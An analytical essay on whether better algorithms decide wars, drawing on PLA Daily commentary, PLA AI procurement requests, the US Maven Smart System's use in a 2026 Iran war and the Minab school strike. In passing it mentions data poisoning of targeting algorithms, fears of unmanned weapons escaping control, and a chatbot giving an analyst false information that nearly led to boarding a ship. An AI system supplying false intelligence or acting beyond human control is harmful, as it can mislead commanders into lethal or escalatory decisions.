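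After the Pentagon ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, Liu Yang (2026) interviewed Liu Wei, who runs a laboratory on human-machine interaction at a Beijing university, for the *Global Times* newspaper report *美军“转正”美科技公司AI系统,专家解读*. Liu Wei said AI would become the "core weapon" of future American wars. He also warned that misidentified targets could lead to civilian deaths, and that it was unclear who would be responsible for an AI's decisions. According to the report, US forces had used Maven and other systems in thousands of precision strikes on Iran in three weeks.

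Neither man mentioned algorithm war. Liu Wei credited Maven with shortening the kill chain and improving accuracy, and expected further gains from adding models and fusing data better. His view is closer to the Pentagon's account of Maven than to Li Minghai's idea of a contest between algorithms. It is also one civilian academic's opinion, so it is weak evidence of what the PLA learned from the war.

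### The doubts in the army's own newspaper

In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Japanese colonel Koichiro Takagi (2025) reviewed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. About 36 percent of them (132) referred to intelligentization or the military use of AI. The most common application was decision-making (40 articles), followed by unmanned weapons (27), propaganda and other "cognitive" operations (14), and battlefield awareness (10).

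Many of the writers were aware of the problems. They pointed out that data from reconnaissance and intercepted messages is unlabeled, and that enemy deception mixes false data with true. Some noted that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word and gives unreliable answers on military subjects missing from its training data. Others worried that unmanned weapons would escape control or start a war by accident.

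Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei (2020) had already listed several such worries in PLA Daily, in *管控好智能化风险* ("Manage the risks of intelligentization well"). Poisoned data could mislead an algorithm. Faster decisions would leave the enemy less time to respond, which would make striking first more tempting. Cheap unmanned forces would lower the cost of going to war, and AI weapons would be hard to contain because software spreads more easily than hardware.

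Takagi found that some writers still favored AI because they expected larger models to develop abilities that current ones lack, and new forms of war to make old problems irrelevant. One comparison was with London's horse manure, which stopped being a crisis when cars replaced horses. That example shows only that some problems go away, and deception is likely to remain a problem for any military that depends on data.

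Xu and Yang offer a better explanation, a prisoner's dilemma in which each great power knows the technology is unreliable but fears falling behind. A military in this position could buy a great deal of AI without believing that algorithms decide wars.

### Doctrine or commentary?

Doctrine is approved guidance on how a force fights, which its officers are trained to follow. Intelligentization in general has official backing. Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, called on the PLA to speed it up in his report to the Party congress on 18 October 2017. Pollpeter and Kerrigan began their sample on that date because of Xi's remark, so Takagi is mistaken in writing that the 2017 congress did not mention the concept. The 2019 white paper also discussed it, and Xi raised it again at the 2022 congress.

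Official endorsement of AI falls far short of a doctrine of algorithm war. In 2021 Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no agreed definition of intelligentized war, and thought the PLA would have to agree on its basic features before it could write doctrine for it. Huang Kun, a scholar at Wuhan University, writes in an undated paper, *中国军事思想中”智能化战争”概念的兴起*, that academic writing is ahead of both strategic documents, which change slowly, and equipment, which develops unevenly. According to Huang, the 2019 military strategy was still to prepare for local wars under informatized conditions.

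The closest thing to doctrine is probably "multi-domain precision warfare", which the PLA regards as its core operational concept, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026). The PLA would use AI to help find weak points in an enemy's military systems and then strike them. Algorithms are important to this concept, but the aim is still to break the enemy's system, and the concept doesn't imply that the side with the better algorithm wins.

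Chinese military writing on algorithm war is therefore better described as commentary. Most of the PLA Daily articles come from a page called "Military Forum", and the page that carried Xu and Yang's warning had a heading for contending views. That page also carried Hu and Wang's doubts about simulations and a piece by Li Jiyong insisting that future infantry must still be ready to fight with bayonets, so an article's appearance there does not show that its view is Chinese doctrine.

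Foreign readers have not always kept the distinction. The Washington Times presented Li Minghai's article as an outline of how the PLA "plans to deploy" AI. In *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, published in a Taiwanese navy journal, Chang Chih-wei treats the algorithm game as the core of the PLA's reformed wargaming and warns that it could turn a future sea battle into a race between algorithms. Chang advises Taiwan's navy to corrupt the PLA's data and lure its software into mistakes, which is sensible whether or not the PLA has reached that stage. Hsieh Yu-lin, writing in a Taiwanese air force journal in 2020, judged that the PLA was still observing, exploring and experimenting.

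The two studies of articles can't show what the PLA believes. CNA's sample shows the range of views in print, but its researchers searched for articles about intelligentization, so it can't show how much the subject matters to the PLA as a whole. Takagi's count is a better measure of that because it includes articles that don't mention AI. But it covers one newspaper in the year after Xi had stressed the subject, with no earlier year for comparison, and Takagi did not count how many writers expected algorithms to decide wars. Officers may also write about AI because they believe in it or because the leadership wants to read about it.

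### What the PLA is trying to buy

The PLA's purchases are harder to fake than enthusiasm for AI. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find these in a larger set of procurement documents, and used a language model to translate them. They then read many of the relevant ones and checked the translations against the Chinese.

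The requests fit much of the argument about data and speed. The PLA wanted software that could combine intelligence from many sources by target location, support targeting decisions, and predict political events from news and social media. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many others were for ways to find American ships and submarines. Probasco and colleagues add that the PLA sees decision support as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Pollpeter and Kerrigan had found no article making that case, but officers writing in the army's newspaper may be reluctant to call their colleagues incompetent.

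Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system, so they look like experiments. The small budgets don't prove a lack of conviction, since Project Maven also began cheaply.

A request shows what a buyer wants, but not whether a company delivered it or whether it worked. The collection leaves out classified requests, which may include the most important ones. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by task, because many were vague or covered several tasks, so readers cannot use the study to rank the PLA's priorities. The documents are no longer online and the authors withheld the references, so it is difficult for others to check the work.

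The collection contains only AI requests, which is its main limitation as evidence about the theory of algorithm war. A military convinced that algorithms had replaced platforms as the source of advantage would presumably shift its budget to match. The collection doesn't show what share of the PLA's money goes to AI, or whether spending on algorithms is growing at the expense of ships and missiles.

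## Do wars turn on whose algorithms are better?

Militaries sometimes buy things that disappoint them, so neither the PLA's purchases nor Maven's growth can show that algorithms decide wars. People who argue that they do tend to treat three claims as one: that algorithms speed up targeting, that faster targeting wins battles, and that a contest between two sides' algorithms decides the war. Most of the public evidence is about the first claim, which could be true even if the other two are false.

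### How much faster is the targeting?

The best-known result comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the Maven Smart System through its Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco reported in 2024 that the corps, using about 20 people, could match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 people and is reputed to be the most efficient in US military history.

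That is roughly a hundredfold reduction in staff, but if the corps only matched the older cell, its strikes came no faster. The comparison also leaves "performance" undefined, so it could mean targets per day, minutes per target or something else. Apart from its interviews, Probasco's team watched one development exercise in June 2023. The corps was shooting at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war. Some of the work those 2,000 people did may also have moved to people outside the cell, such as those who maintain its data feeds.

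Army leaders hope to go much further and make a thousand decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

The other well-known figure comes from the 2026 war in Iran. With the system's help, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before the system existed. CSIS doesn't name the earlier campaign or explain how it calculated the multiple. The opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq would be an obvious comparison, but a fair one would have to account for how many aircraft and missiles were within range each time.

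The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The software probably didn't have to find them all that day. Central Command keeps a list of targets that the United States has compiled over decades, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, which drew on interviews with former military leaders. Both accounts could be true if the software mostly sorted and ranked sites that people had listed long before.

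Brian Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that the US carried out 13,500 strikes in Iran and that Maven supported almost all of them. "Support" could mean anything from proposing a target to displaying it on a map.

The software probably increased the number of targets US forces could handle in a day. The size of the increase is much less clear, because these accounts include no comparison of the same work with and without the software.

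People can also easily mistake a gain in one step of the kill chain for a gain in the whole chain. In a hypothetical case, a strike on a missile launcher takes 100 minutes from the start of the search to the damage assessment, and a vision model then makes the search ten times faster.

| Step | Minutes before | Search ten times faster | All steps but the attack ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
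| Find the launcher | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Fix its location | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Track it | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Choose a weapon and get approval | 15 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Attack, including the missile's flight | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Assess the damage | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 46 |

Making the search ten times faster shortens the chain by only 18 percent, and even an instant search would leave 80 minutes. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If a step takes a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here *p* is 0.2 and *s* is 10, which gives about 1.22. A tenfold speedup of every step except the attack more than halves the total time, which supports connecting the steps as Maven does. But the attack then takes 40 of the remaining 46 minutes, and targeting software can't shorten a missile's flight by making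 it fly faster.

The slowest step limits how many targets a force can strike per day, because a staff can work on many targets at once. If analysts can prepare 10 targets an hour and aircraft can strike 30, making the analysts ten times faster raises the number struck from 10 an hour to 30, not 100.

### What the speed achieved in Iran

Speed matters most against targets that can move. In the illustration, a launcher that drives off after an hour escapes the 82-minute chain but not the 46-minute one. A slower force can still hit a building the next day. The useful measure for Iran would therefore be how many mobile weapons US forces hit before the weapons fired or moved, and how many a slower force would have hit. CSIS doesn't divide the 1,000 targets into fixed and mobile ones, or report how many the strikes destroyed.

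The course of the war gives some reason to be cautious about how much algorithms matter. The opening day supposedly went at ten times the old pace, but it did not end the war. US forces were still using Claude in their operations in mid-March, and Hudson's total is more than 13 times the first day's minimum, though several strikes may hit one target. Planners may always have expected the campaign to last weeks, and the fast start may have shortened it or saved American lives. Still, the United States had far more aircraft and long-range weapons than Iran and would probably have dominated the air war even with slower software.

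Even a complete list of destroyed targets would not show what the strikes achieved politically. Governments bomb to make an opponent give something up or to stop it from doing something. Strike counts can't show that the strikes achieved such a result or that slower targeting would have failed, and crediting Maven would require showing both.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Reports in March gave higher totals of at least 165 (Michigan Public, 2026) and at least 175 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

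Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that an initial military inquiry had found by 5 March that US forces were likely responsible. President Trump publicly blamed Iran that month. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation, and officials later said its report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the department planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since.

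The investigators' findings are therefore known mainly through leaks. Torpey cites a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the review described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, and too much reliance on Maven.

The intelligence failure began years before the war. US databases listed the compound as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017 walls and separate entrances seem to have separated the school from the neighbouring base, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Three sources told CNN that senior officials later ignored repeated warnings to recheck old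 intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

According to the officials, the site then went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users at Central Command expected the software to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is unclear why. Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added features to check for such inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said they had already caught some.

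If the officials are right, Maven contributed to the strike in a limited way. It recommended a site that people had already misclassified, and its users trusted it to catch a kind of error it apparently wasn't checking for. None of these reports describes a vision model mistaking the school for a barracks. The officials spoke anonymously about an unpublished review, so its final findings could differ.

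Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI in March, before these details came out. They were describing how the military normally selects fixed targets, and overreliance on software is a human failure anyway. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) lists Minab with earlier American errors, including a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. That strike came two years before Project Maven began, so this kind of mistake can happen without AI.

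Speed may still have made the mistake harder to catch. Maven cut work on the target list from hours to minutes, and Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the opening assault left less time for further confirmation. Planners may have good reason to hit many fixed sites at once, before the enemy can react, but they can check those sites in the preceding weeks. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's remaining teams reviewed the site. CSIS writes that the system can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. That is possible if commanders use some of the saved time to check targets, which Central Command evidently did not do here.

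In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. They concluded that it had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond mere negligence". These findings about American conduct don't depend on how much Maven contributed.

One terrible error isn't enough to establish an error rate. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House said all the targets in Iran were legitimate, while The New York Times and others reported the destruction of civilian facilities. It remains unknown whether Maven made such errors more or less common.

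### Why Iran cannot test a contest of algorithms

The United States and Iran are a poor test of whether better algorithms decide wars, because they differed in almost everything, not only their algorithms. Iran had no known equivalent of Maven, but it also had a far weaker air force and fewer long-range precision weapons. Either algorithms or aircraft could therefore explain an American success equally well. An American failure wouldn't refute Li Minghai's "algorithm game" either, since Li had first-rank militaries in mind.

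The theory is most plausible when the two forces are evenly matched. In another invented example, each side has 100 missile launchers, and each launcher has an even chance of destroying an enemy launcher in every round. If both sides fire together, they shrink at the same rate, to 50 each and then 25. If better software lets one side always fire a few minutes earlier, its first salvo destroys 50 launchers, and the surviving 50 destroy only 25 in reply. After the next exchange, the faster side has about 69 launchers and the slower side about 12, which the faster side's third salvo destroys.

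This works because it assumes that each side sees everything, never runs out of missiles and always follows its software correctly, and that the leading side never loses its lead. The main objections are to these assumptions.

An algorithm that selects targets quickly will waste missiles if it can't tell real targets from decoys. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) interviewed Aero Center, a Ukrainian drone maker, which said camouflage hinders automatic targeting. Military Times also cites Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures date from 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to current software.

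The usual reply is that better algorithms will detect deception, especially by comparing data from several sensors. This can work against a crude decoy, since a painted launcher may fool a camera without giving off the heat or radio signals of a real one. Extra sensors help less when the error is in the military's own records, as it was at Minab, where nobody had to deceive the Americans. A better model might have picked out the soccer pitch, but only if someone had given it recent images and used it to check the site.

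If the same models reach both sides within a few months of each other, a lead helps only a side that happens to fight during those months. The Pentagon replaced Claude with rival companies' models in 2026, and its officials reported no loss of capability. If several suppliers' models can do the job about equally well, the model is probably not the decisive advantage.

Someone who believes better algorithms give a lasting advantage can answer that a military's labelled data, connections to sensors and experience with the software spread far more slowly than a general-purpose model. A rival can't download what the 18th Airborne Corps and its developers learned from working together. On this view the advantage can last, but much of it comes from the organisation around the algorithm.

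Once missiles run short, factories matter more than further gains in targeting speed. The army hopes to make a thousand targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, a force that chose to strike half the targets would order 13,500 strikes in 27 hours, which is Hudson's total for the whole Iran campaign. Few militaries could supply weapons at that pace for long.

Better software could help a military get more out of a limited stock of weapons, by choosing more valuable targets or avoiding those already destroyed. A side that needed half as many missiles to destroy each launcher would in effect double its stock. This is probably the best reply for believers in algorithms, and militaries could test it by recording how many weapons they use per confirmed kill. Counting the targets struck wouldn't test it, because the count rises even when the strikes weren't worth making.

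**People and organisations.** In Minab the analyst's note and the target list were in separate systems, and most of the staff who might have caught the error had gone. The problem is wider than one command. CSIS cites an April 2025 report in which Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, found duplicated work, restrictive data rules and no guiding framework in the Pentagon's effort to link its forces' sensors and command systems.

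Software can fix some of this, as Palantir's new checks may show. Full autonomy would also remove the 72-second problem, and its advocates can argue that a slow human check is a handicap against an enemy without one. But human approval also protects against bad data, and the Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times all said they leave the final decision to an operator. Their caution deserves some weight because they are fighting a capable opponent and have good reason to want speed.

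In the salvo example, the side that fires first has an advantage, which creates the temptation that Xu and Yang warned about in PLA Daily. A side that gives in to it may fire on a warning it hasn't checked. Torpey describes how the US military nearly boarded a Chinese-flagged ship after a chatbot gave a special operations analyst false information that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. A faster system would have left less time to find the mistake, and the side with the better algorithm could still lose a great deal in a war that neither side wanted.

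Faster analysis could also calm a crisis, because a government that collects its facts in ten minutes instead of an hour has 50 more minutes to think. Whether it uses that time depends on its commanders and on how much it fears the other side's speed. Minab is a discouraging precedent, but it was part of an opening assault, which is different from a crisis that leaders are trying to contain.

A war between two advanced militaries would provide the most direct evidence. Russia's war in Ukraine comes closer to that than the war with Iran did, since both sides use large numbers of drones and adapt to each other. But the two armies also differ in manpower, artillery and foreign support, so it would still be hard to attribute the result to software.

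Exercises could separate these causes much better. Two evenly matched forces could fight repeatedly with the same weapons and data, free to hide and plant false information throughout, and exchange their software halfway through. If the side that received the winner's software then began to win, that would be strong evidence for the theory. Organisers could then hold the software constant and vary the missile stocks, the quality of the data or the time allowed for human review. If halving the missiles changed the result more often than exchanging the algorithms, that would be evidence against the theory. Scarlet Dragon, at least as Probasco describes it, tested how efficiently one side could strike practice targets, not whether better algorithms decide who wins.
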